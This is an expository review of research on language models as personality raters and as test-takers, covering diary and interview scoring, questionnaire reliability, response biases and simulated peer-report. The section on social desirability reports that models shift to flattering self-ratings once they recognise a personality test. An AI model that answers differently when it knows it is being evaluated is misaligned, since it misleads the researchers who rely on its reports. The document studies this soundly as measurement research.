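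This is much stronger evidence that a person's words can reveal personality. However, according to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's announcement of the results, the researchers compared the models' agreement with benchmarks from other research rather than testing the models directly against friends or family. A friend of these participants might have done better or worse than the benchmark. The two groups together had only a little over 160 people.

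Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used the diaries of 108 people from the same project to measure forms of psychological disorder, such as constant negative emotion or hostility towards others. Each evening for about two weeks, participants spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, who was there, how they had behaved and how they had felt. Each person produced about 1,800 words in total. The average score of six models correlated with self-reports at .42 across people. With 108 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .25 to .56.

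Some of the evidence came from interviews that clinical psychology trainees had held with the participants, rather than from questionnaires. The models' scores for every kind of disorder were related to problems the interviewers had found. The scores for antagonism and excessive self-control worked less well, because their links with other measures differed from those of the matching self-reports.

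In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement. They used interviews in which 518 adults talked for about 15 minutes about their daily lives and stressful or positive experiences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini read the transcripts and estimated all five traits. Asking it to reason about the speaker's emotions and language before answering made almost no difference.

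In an October 2026 follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues tried the newer GPT-5 mini and also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on interviews paired with self-reports. The table gives the correlations with self-report, including those for both fine-tuning runs.

| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned |
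|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .04 | −.09 | .39 and .17 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .07 | .63 and .63 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .16 | .69 and .72 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | −.03 | .42 and .40 |
| Openness | .02 | −.03 | −.09 and −.14 |

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that models' personality ratings agreed more closely with self-report as researchers customized the models more. Without fine-tuning, only conscientiousness had a correlation above .15, but with fine-tuning, the correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness were higher than most friends achieve.

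The fine-tuned results need some caution, though. The interviews came from five separate projects, with participants including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured people and first-year students, and the questions differed between projects. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could learn to give a high score to anyone who mentioned firefighting. It would then predict self-reports well across the whole sample without being able to tell more conscientious firefighters from less conscientious ones. Results for the pooled sample can't rule this out. The test also used a single group of about 100 people.

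### Why the results differ

The type of text may partly explain why Wright and colleagues found much better agreement than the interview studies did without fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more in unconstrained narratives than in answers to set questions. The diary question also asked directly about behaviour and feelings, which personality questionnaires cover. But the interviews also brought up emotions, since they covered coping and frightening events. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, because the interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words, more than two weeks of diary entries.

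The models differed too. Wright and colleagues averaged ratings from seven models, which removes some of each model's peculiarities, just as averaging ratings from several friends does. Zhu and colleagues reported results for one small model at a time, and the newer GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini.

The scoring method may matter as much as the choice of model. Wright and colleagues had the models answer personality questions as each participant would, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked for five trait scores directly. Answering specific questions divides a vague judgement into smaller ones. It also means the model is predicting the participant's own answers, which the researchers then use to judge its accuracy.

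The interview studies also used a crude questionnaire as their standard of comparison. It had ten statements, two for each trait, and its reliability (alpha) ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. The correlations are still low after correcting for this. GPT-4.1 mini's best, .25 for conscientiousness, rises only to .25 / √.69, or .30.

Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time on the same people, so the main cause remains uncertain. A useful test would apply Wright's models and questions to the interviews, and Zhu's to the diaries. Until then, the safest reading is that some scoring methods can detect some traits in some kinds of text, and that researchers need to check any new combination before assuming it works.

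### Self-report, peer-report or a hybrid

It helps to classify methods by who produces the words, who judges them, and what the target has to do. The table does this for the methods covered so far.

| Method | Who produces the words | Who judges the trait | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | The researcher | The target | Rates statements about himself or herself |
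| Peer-report questionnaire | The researcher | Someone who knows the target | Nothing |
| Czech letters | The target | Two strangers or ChatGPT | Writes to someone for a practical purpose |
| Video diaries | The target | Several language models | Describes an event and his or her feelings |
| The 2022 procedure | The model under study | Another model, the classifier | Continues a questionnaire statement |

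People who fill in a personality questionnaire judge their own personality. A woman who gives "I don't talk a lot" a 4 has compared herself with other people and summed up years of conversations. Someone writing a letter of complaint doesn't make that kind of judgement, so the reader has to decide what the letter shows about her, as a peer would, although the reader may never have met her.

In a text-based analogue of self-report, such as the 2022 procedure, the target therefore supplies the words and an outsider interprets them. Calling this hybrid self-report leaves out the outsider's interpretation, and calling it peer-report leaves out that the evidence comes from the target.

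Writing can be closer to self-report or to a sample of behaviour. When people write answers to a personality questionnaire, as in Derek Mracek's 2020 test, they may state the judgement themselves ("I'm quiet with strangers"), and the scorer mostly translates it into a number. A letter of complaint is closer to a sample of behaviour, like the recordings that Vazire and Mehl made of daily life. The diaries fall in between, because they contain both descriptions of feelings and unintended clues in how people tell the story.

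Ringwald and colleagues told their models to "respond as if you are the participant", but the resulting ratings are still not self-reports, because the models had access only to what the participant chose to mention. If someone left a worry out of the diary, a model can only guess at it, whereas that person would remember it.

Fine-tuning a model on people's self-reports trains it to predict them as an outsider, so its scores aren't self-reports either. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe their scores as predictions of self-reported traits, not direct measurements of personality.

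### The errors a hybrid inherits

Writing shares the main weakness of self-report because the target controls the words. An applicant can claim to be punctual in a cover letter as easily as on a questionnaire, and a diarist can leave out the quarrel he started. If someone flatters himself in both his writing and his self-report, the text score will agree with the self-report without being accurate. High agreement can therefore partly reflect a shared bias, so evidence from another source, such as the clinical interviews, is especially valuable.

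People also can't write about traits they haven't noticed. But a man who doesn't know he is grouchy may still sound grouchy, which gives writing scored by a judge an advantage over a questionnaire. Whether the score reflects his grouchiness depends on the judge. Training a model to match self-reports doesn't reward it for detecting his grouchiness, because he rates himself as cheerful.

The hybrid shares the limits of peer-report as an outside view. The judge sees only a small part of the target's life and has no access to thoughts the target doesn't write down. Most peers have known the target for months or years, while the readers of the Czech letters had fewer than 200 words at a time. A text scorer has no friendship with the target to bias its ratings, but they can still be too favourable, as ChatGPT's were for the letters.

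Prejudice is another risk. In the Facebook study, women rated themselves as more agreeable and more neurotic than men rated themselves. Both GPT models scored women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, with no difference in neuroticism. Peters and Matz couldn't tell whether this came from stereotypes in the models' training or from differences in how men and women present themselves online. A human reader could make the same error for either reason.

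Models trained on much of the same writing may well share some stereotypes, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove those.

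## Giving models the questionnaire directly

Karra and colleagues scored free text partly because a base model such as GPT-2 may not respond with any of a questionnaire's five answers. Instruction-tuned models usually do, so researchers can give them the same statements and scale as a person and score their answers the same way, without a classifier. This looks much more like self-report, but it is still unclear what a model's rating of 4 for "I am the life of the party" describes.

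### A test of 18 models

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave questionnaires to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Several came in pairs, a base model and an instruction-tuned version of the same size. The main questionnaire was the 300-statement IPIP-NEO, and the second was the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI), which comes from a different research tradition. Eleven more tests measured related characteristics, such as aggression and creativity.

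Serapio-García and colleagues put one statement in each prompt. They told the model to answer as someone who matched a short description, such as "I like to remodel homes", and ended the prompt with the rating scale. They combined 50 descriptions with five wordings of the instruction and five of the scale, which made 1,250 prompts for each statement and 523,750 ratings per model. They recorded the option to which the model assigned the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. Because every statement had its own prompt, earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

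The prompts included the descriptions because a correlation needs many respondents, and a model that always gives the same answers counts as only one. With 1,250 versions of the prompt, each model could stand in for 1,250 respondents. The resulting statistics therefore compare one model's answers in different roles rather than one model with another.

The researchers then applied four tests that psychologists use on human questionnaires:

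1. Reliability: the statements for one trait should produce consistent ratings, as measured by Cronbach's alpha and two similar statistics.
2. Convergent validity: a trait's score on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with the same trait's score on the BFI.
3. Discriminant validity: that correlation should be higher, by at least .40 on average, than the correlations between different traits.
4. Criterion validity: the scores should be related to the eleven other tests as they are in people. Agreeableness, for instance, should go with low aggression.

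The table shows the second and third tests for some of the models.

| Model | Type | Same trait on both questionnaires | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
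| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

Instruction tuning made the biggest difference. PaLM 62B's alphas ranged from −.55 to .67, while the reliability figures for its instruction-tuned version averaged in the mid to high .90s. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones mostly did better. Every base model failed, which suggests that Karra and colleagues were right not to ask GPT-2 for ratings.

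The last column is less reassuring than it looks because the models' scores for different traits are also correlated. For GPT-4o, a same-trait correlation of .90 and a lead of .48 imply an average correlation of about .42 between different traits, ignoring the sign. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure is .56. The Big Five are only weakly correlated in people, so the models' scores already distinguished the traits less clearly than people's scores do.

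### Changing the scores with a prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to set the models' scores. They combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels of each trait. For 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score changed by 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels, while Mistral 7B Instruct's changed by only .78.

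Setting all five traits at once was harder. The small Flan-PaLM 8B moved from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt specified only agreeableness, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also specified the other four traits. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still shifted by at least 2.5 points.

So far, the researchers had checked questionnaire answers only against other questionnaire answers, and a single habit of answering could affect them all. They therefore had four models write social media updates under the same 2,250 personality prompts, and scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, software that estimates personality from text. These scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 for people in earlier research.

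The correlation shows that the model followed the same instruction in two tasks, not that models describe themselves more accurately than people do. If a prompt asks for someone extremely talkative, a capable model will give "I am the life of the party" a 5 and then write a post about a party. Nobody had given the people in the earlier research a personality to act out. The prompts also covered the whole range from extremely low to extremely high, which makes correlations larger. The result shows that a requested personality carries over from ratings to text, which is useful to anyone designing a chatbot, but it provides little information about a model that has received no such request.

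*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, makes the suitably narrow claim that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations". In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García adds that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a real task.

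### Answers that follow the order of the options

A person's extraversion score shouldn't depend on whether "very accurate" is the first or last option. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, tested whether this holds for base models (GPT-2, two GPT-Neo models and two OPT models). They gave the models about 1,000 statements with five options labelled A to E, then repeated the test with the options reversed.

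GPT-NeoX-20B's openness score fell from 3.38 to 2.62, and its neuroticism score from 3.60 to 2.38. The explanation is simple. In the original order, the model chose "very accurate", which was option A, for 98.9% of the statements. Suppose that 60% of the openness statements are direct and 40% are reversed. A respondent who always picks "very accurate" then scores

.60 × 5 + .40 × 1 = 3.4

When the options are reversed, A means "very inaccurate", and the same habit gives

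.60 × 1 + .40 × 5 = 2.6

Both results are almost exactly what GPT-NeoX-20B scored. Its openness score therefore reflected only the proportion of direct statements in the questionnaire. OPT-30B seems to have had the same problem with option D, "moderately inaccurate", which it chose for 93% of the statements. Its openness score rose from 2.83 to 3.19 when D meant "moderately accurate" instead. Neither score would have looked suspicious on its own, since the human average for openness was 3.44.

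In a follow-up, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) also tested different wordings of the same question and again found that changing the order of the options changed the scores.

### Agreement with opposite statements

Instruction-tuned models read the options better, but they have another habit. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same fifty IPIP statements that Karra and colleagues had used as prompts, and compared the answers with those of just over a million people. They measured what they call agree bias:

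agree bias = average score on direct statements − average score on reversed statements

Agree bias is the average score on the direct statements minus the average on the reversed ones, both taken after the usual rescoring, so a consistent respondent should get about 0. Someone who rates every statement 4 scores 4 on the direct statements and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones, for an agree bias of 2.

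People had an average agree bias close to 0. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5, well outside the normal human range.

Sühr and colleagues then looked for the five factors in the models' answers. They had each model answer the 60-statement BFI-2, a newer version of the BFI, as 100 different characters, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In human data, the answers fall into five groups, one for each trait, and people who agree with a trait's direct statements tend to disagree with its reversed ones. None of the models produced this pattern, though GPT-4 showed traces of it.

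Yet the questionnaire would have passed an ordinary reliability check. Averaged over the five traits, alpha was at least .85 for Llama 2 and .90 for GPT-4, against .87 for people. Alpha rises whenever the ratings in a scale move together, whatever the cause. If some characters lead a model to give more flattering answers throughout, the ratings for conscientiousness will move together, but so will those for every other trait.

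This partly conflicts with the favourable results of Serapio-García and colleagues, who also had models play characters. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the 300-statement questionnaire may work better, or that the PaLM models may be better at imitating a variety of people. The two teams also set different standards. Scores can agree across two questionnaires, and so pass the test of convergent validity, even if the five traits aren't clearly separate.

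### Better answers when the test is obvious

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire in batches, varying the batch size from 1 to 20 statements and starting a new session for each batch. One statement gives a model little sign that it is taking a personality test, while twenty make it obvious. The table shows how GPT-4's scores changed.

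| Trait | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction that people consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population. All eight models tested showed some shift. When the number of statements rose from one to ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

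Two further results suggest that recognizing the test explains at least part of why answers shift when a model gets statements in a batch. After five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, a single statement shifted its answers about as much as a batch of five. Consistency may also contribute, since a model that has just given itself a high rating may go on giving high ratings.

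A habit of agreeing doesn't fully explain the shift either. When Salecha and colleagues reversed all the statements, so that the flattering answer was usually to disagree, GPT-4's shift fell but was still 0.54 standard deviations.

Asking about one statement at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, probably reduces the effect. But GPT-4 scored near the middle on extraversion in one condition and fairly high in the other, and the questionnaire offers no way to tell which score is correct. People also present themselves more favorably when something depends on the result, but a psychologist can at least compare their answers with reports from their friends.

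### What newer models still do

All of these experiments used models that are now old. The best recent check of whether models agree with opposite statements is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, one statement at a time, and compared them with 20,993 people. Forty-six had public weights, and the other ten were commercial, including three versions each of GPT-5.4 and Claude.

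Their analysis separates a respondent's trait level, θ, from a response bias, b, which is a tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the statement says. On a scale from 1 to 5, before any rescoring:

average rating of direct statements = θ + b

average rating of reversed statements = 6 − θ + b

A model that averages 4 on the direct extraversion statements and 3 on the reversed ones therefore has a θ of 3.5 and a b of 0.5. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on direct statements will have low averages on reversed ones, and the correlation between the two averages, ρ, will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. The share of the differences that comes from bias is

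share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 in people and +.68 in the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five of the models with public weights gave the same answer to all 300 statements.

Some models were biased towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Sühr and colleagues had suggested that models learn to agree because the people who rate their answers in training like agreement. This explanation can't account for the models that tend to disagree.

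Commercial models showed less bias than open models. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly double on openness and extraversion. Averaged over the personality and risk-taking tests with enough statements or choices of both kinds, bias was 0.23 for commercial models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average human profile. The claim that bias explains more than four fifths of the differences is based mostly on the 46 open models, none with more than 70 billion parameters. Ten commercial models are too few for a separate estimate.

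Other recent work finds the problem in leading models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) covers models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports an alpha of .167 for extraversion because the models scored 3.89 on direct statements and 3.26 on reversed ones. Openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism had acceptable alphas of .72 to .80. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey participants, a Qwen model contradicted itself on opposing personality statements at a rate of .24, compared with .08 for people. The same model came closest to the overall distribution of human answers on another set of Big Five questions, so a model can give realistic answers on average and still answer inconsistently.

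There is less evidence on how option order affects the newest models. Meyer and colleagues reversed the scale for the open models and found that this didn't remove the effects of response bias, but they tested the commercial models only in the standard order. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) kept the options the same and changed the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version gave fairly stable scores, while other models' scores shifted more.

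Models also still give socially desirable answers. *GenPT* proposes an alternative based on open-ended responses to stories, inkblots and unfinished sentences, and presents evidence that Big Five questionnaire scores still shift when the prompt makes desirability relevant. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) replaces single ratings with 30 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair concern different traits but are about equally flattering, so neither choice makes the model look much better than the other.

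### Whether the Big Five describe models

Even perfectly consistent answers would not show that these five traits are the right ones for a model. In *Personality Without Persons?*, the broadest study of this question so far, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared five inventories and then gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families.

Meyer and colleagues first examined content validity, or whether the statements suit what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. They found that the original statements, written for humans, weren't good enough, but that statements adapted for language models could be. One of their examples, "I like to go to parties", assumes a body and a social life. A model can rate this statement, but its rating can't summarize years of going to parties or avoiding them, as a person's would.

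The second result is about telling models apart. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Even if that figure referred to single ratings, which are always noisy, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging ten of them would raise the models' share only to

10 × .03 / (1 + 9 × .03) = .24

which is far below the .80 that psychologists expect of a good scale. And if the finding of Meyer and colleagues applied here as well, most of the 3% would be response bias. The part due to traits would be somewhere between 0.3% and 0.6% of the total. The two studies used different models and inventories, so this is only a rough guide.

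Models may get similar questionnaire scores because they really are alike. Companies train most of them to be helpful, polite and calm, and a good questionnaire should then give them similar scores, so low variance alone doesn't show that a questionnaire is bad. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* partly fits this explanation. Recent models scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness, and their scores were closer together, but they differed in how far they were from the human averages.

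The third result is harder to explain in this way. In the models' answers, four of the five human factors merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. A model's score on one of these traits therefore predicts about 85% of the variance in another, so four separate scores contain hardly more information than one. Psychologists measure the traits separately in people because many hard-working people are shy and many kind people are disorganized.

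That one dimension may be mostly social desirability. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that instruction tuning had shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. Models with more of this training would then score better on several traits at once, which would make those traits correlate. Small differences between models may also contribute to the merging, because when respondents barely differ in the traits, any shared influence on their answers accounts for most of the correlations. Either way, the answers don't contain enough detail to rank chatbots separately on four or five traits.

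Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality, and that researchers need tests developed for models. Their evidence is strong for comparisons between models. It doesn't overturn the finding that a large model can play a requested personality consistently, because that finding concerns differences between prompts given to the same model. A company may therefore still be able to use a questionnaire to check whether its chatbot has adopted the cheerful character in its instructions, but probably not to find out which of two chatbots is more conscientious.

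The shift after instruction tuning may mean that training made the models behave more agreeably, or only that it taught them to rate themselves as more agreeable. A questionnaire can't show which happened, because both would produce the same scores.

### Back to open-ended answers

In *LMLPA* (Language Model Linguistic Personality Assessment), Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) responded to these problems by giving up the rating scale. When they had reversed the options in the BFI and compared the answers, Cohen's weighted kappa was only .401, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also object that statements such as "I see myself as someone who can be moody" assume emotional experiences, which they think language models can't have.

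Their method works as follows:

1. They rewrite the BFI's statements as open-ended questions about how the model uses language. "Is talkative", for instance, might become a question about how much the model says in a conversation.
2. Psychology experts review the questions to check that they still address the intended traits.
3. The model answers in its own words.
4. A second model, the AI rater, reads each answer and gives it a numerical trait score.

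Zheng and colleagues needed varied answers to validate the method, so they gave the models descriptions of different characters and personalities, as Serapio-García and colleagues had done. To keep chance out of the comparison, they set GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 to produce almost the same text every time for a given prompt. They then tested whether the scores were reliable and used principal component analysis, as Sühr and colleagues had in looking for the five factors, to see which answers varied together. They also examined whether the kind of zero-shot classifier used in the 2022 study could serve as a rater. They conclude that models have distinct personality traits and that LMLPA can measure them.

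These tests are the right ones to start with, but they have the same limitation as the earlier ones. If the variation comes from prompts that describe a personality, a clear pattern in the scores shows that the models followed the descriptions and that the rater detected this. It doesn't show that models differ in lasting ways without such prompts, and Zierahn and colleagues found little difference of that kind.

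Free text fixes the problem of option order for the model under study, because the model has no options to choose from. It can't score high by always picking A or by giving every statement a 4. An open question also avoids a weakness of the 2022 procedure, in which the model had to continue a statement that already described a personality. The model can also qualify a written answer, for example by writing that its replies are long when a user asks for detail and short otherwise, which a number from 1 to 5 can't express.

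However, the rater brings back some of the problems that the open questions removed. It has to turn ambiguous answers into numbers, and it may favor certain numbers or score generously, as ChatGPT did when it read the Czech letters. Researchers can check for this by having people score some of the same answers or by reversing the rater's scale.

Social desirability is a bigger problem. Questions about the warmth, care or curiosity of one's language look like a personality test in any format, and a model can give flattering answers in sentences as easily as in numbers. The answers are also still self-descriptions. If a model describes its replies as short but then produces a page of text, a rater who sees only the description will score it as concise.

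Meyer and colleagues suggest, but hadn't tested, an easier fix that keeps the numerical ratings. They propose reversing the scale for half the statements in a questionnaire, so that a habit of choosing high ratings or a particular position cancels out. This would deal with response bias, but a model that can recognize the flattering answer could still choose it on either version of the scale.

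## Using other language models as peers

Karra and colleagues did not use peer-report because they would have had to decide who counts as a model's peer. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had language models play the friends, relatives and coworkers of a target model, talk with it and then rate its personality.

### How the simulation worked

GPT-4o played 100 targets, each with a name, an age, a gender and a personality profile. The profile set every Big Five trait at a level from 1 to 6, and Huang and Hadfi expressed each level in three adjectives. An extraversion level of 2, for example, could become "timid", "silent" and "unsociable". They listed all fifteen adjectives in random order in the prompt and told the model to reflect them in its responses.

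The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. Each target got 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five friends, five family members and five people from work. The observers had no personality profile. GPT-4o chose a specific relationship for each pair, such as cousin or mentor.
2. GPT-4o wrote five everyday situations for each pair that might bring out the target's personality, without suggesting how the target would react.
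3. The target and the observer talked through each situation. The observer spoke first, and the conversation ended when both indicated that it was over.
4. The target rated itself on the fifty-statement IPIP questionnaire, and each observer rated the target on the same statements. Huang and Hadfi averaged the observers' ratings.

Each target took part in 75 conversations, and collecting all its reports cost about $2.90. Expense is a common reason for not collecting peer-reports on people, but it is hardly a concern here.

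In one published conversation, Jacob asks Ethan, whom he mentors, how to divide resources on a project. Ethan's profile has the lowest possible level of agreeableness. Ethan suggests sticking with what the team already does and apologizes for not being more help. Afterwards, Ethan rates his own agreeableness at 1.7 out of 5, Jacob rates it at 2.8, and the average rating from all 15 observers is 3.0.

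### What agreed with what

Huang and Hadfi compared the ratings with the assigned profiles and, for 16 cases, with human ratings. Two native English speakers read five conversations between a target and one observer, then rated the target on the same fifty statements. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only how two sources order the targets. The last column instead gives an ordinary correlation between the two human raters.

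| Trait | Profile and self-report | Profile and observers | Human raters and self-report | Human raters and observers | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 | .69 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 | .73 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 | .59 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 | .45 |

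The self-reports matched the assigned profiles almost perfectly, while the observers' ratings matched them less well, especially on openness. The observers' ratings agreed with the human raters' more closely than the self-reports did on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and slightly less closely on conscientiousness and extraversion. Huang and Hadfi conclude that a model's self-report mainly reflects its prompt, and that observers' ratings better reflect how it behaves.

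They repeated the comparison with two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. The observers were again closer to the human raters on the same three traits, and this time on conscientiousness too. On extraversion, the observers were closer for Qwen2.5 (.90 against .76) but further away for Llama-3 (.60 against .78).

### Different evidence for the target and the observers

The claim about self-report is hard to dispute, because the prompt for the self-report contained the fifteen adjectives. The correlations of .93 to .97 therefore show that GPT-4o can use the information in its prompt.

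The claim about observers is weaker. The self-report prompt left out the conversations, so the target had no record of what it had said in them, whereas a person filling in a questionnaire remembers some of his or her own behaviour. The observers and the human raters judged from conversations and never saw the adjectives. Two raters who rely on the same kind of evidence tend to agree with each other more than with someone who has different evidence, even if all three are equally good judges.

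A fairer test would show the target its conversations but not the adjectives. If its ratings then agreed with the human raters' as well as the observers' ratings did, the observers' advantage would come from what they had read rather than from being separate from the target.

The same difference in evidence may explain what Huang and Hadfi call a bias in self-report. On average, the observers rated the targets 0.91 points higher on agreeableness and 0.39 points higher on conscientiousness than the targets rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to please users distorts their self-ratings. Ethan's case suggests a simpler explanation. His self-rating followed the instruction to be disagreeable, but GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, didn't act that way. If so, the training distorted the model's behavior, and the self-rating accurately described a character the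 model didn't fully play.

### How much the human ratings can show

With 16 cases, a correlation of .42 is compatible with a true value from about −.10 to .76, so the observers' lead on neuroticism (.42 against .22) could easily be chance. Their lead on openness is much larger, but the human ratings used as the standard for that trait are unreliable. The two raters agreed at only .31, and by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of 2 × .31 / 1.31, or .47. Openness may not have shown in conversations about things like project budgets, which would also explain why the observers had the most trouble recovering it from the profiles.

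Huang and Hadfi also report that the observers' ratings were closer than the self-ratings to the human ratings in absolute terms, on every trait and with all three models. This is less impressive than it sounds because raters who stay near the middle of the scale will usually be closer to other cautious raters. Many profiles were extreme, so the self-ratings were too.

GPT-4o played both the targets and the observers, so the observers could have recovered the profile from cues that a human reader would miss or interpret differently. For example, if GPT-4o associates timidity with a particular way of talking, it will use that association both when it plays a timid target and when it rates one. Huang and Hadfi report no test in which one company's model observed another's.

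As in the questionnaire tests by Serapio-García and colleagues, the targets differed because they were given different prompts, so the correlations contain no information about GPT-4o's default character.

### Why the gain stops at five to seven observers

Huang and Hadfi also varied the number of observers from 1 to 15. For conscientiousness, the correlation with the assigned profile rose sharply up to five observers and then settled at about .85. Extraversion and agreeableness settled at a similar level, and neuroticism needed slightly more than seven observers. Openness stayed near .60. Huang and Hadfi recommend five to seven observers and compare this number to the roughly five people in the innermost circle of a human social network.

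The formula for averaging several texts by the same writer also applies to observers, and it gives a simpler explanation of the early plateau. Suppose one observer's ratings correlate with the profile at .75 and with another observer's ratings at .80 (both numbers are invented). The average of five observers' ratings would then correlate with the profile at .82 and the average of fifteen at .83, with a limit of .75 / √.80, or .84, for any number of observers. Human raters agree with each other much less. If the two correlations were .50 and .35, five raters would reach .72 and fifteen .80, with almost the same limit. Observers who closely resemble one another should therefore plateau early, whereas psychologists may need up to ten acquaintances for a reliable average. The plateau doesn't show that the observers are right, because averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

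Research on LLM judges suggests that such errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of short texts were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When k judges' errors correlate at ρ on average, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

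The average correlation was .39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The first five provided 90% of that, and adding more similar models could not raise the total above about 2.6. Kohli roughly estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their judgments much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, pairs from different companies shared about as many errors as pairs of Google's Gemini models. Small open models shared far fewer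 errors with the leading ones (.07) but were also much less accurate.

Personality ratings don't have right answers as these tasks do, so the figures don't apply directly to them. Huang and Hadfi's observers each read different conversations, which made them more independent than these judges in one respect. But they were all copies of one model, so they probably interpreted what they read in even more similar ways than these judges did.

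### Simulated patients and human experts

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the human check by using professional raters and a clinical questionnaire with matching self-report and observer forms. The questionnaire measures symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on a scale from 0 to 36. Seven models played people with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms, or received no role. Each model described a typical workday and then completed the self-report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro read the description without seeing the role and completed the observer form.

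In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral listener for 18 turns, and the researchers collected both kinds of rating during the conversation.

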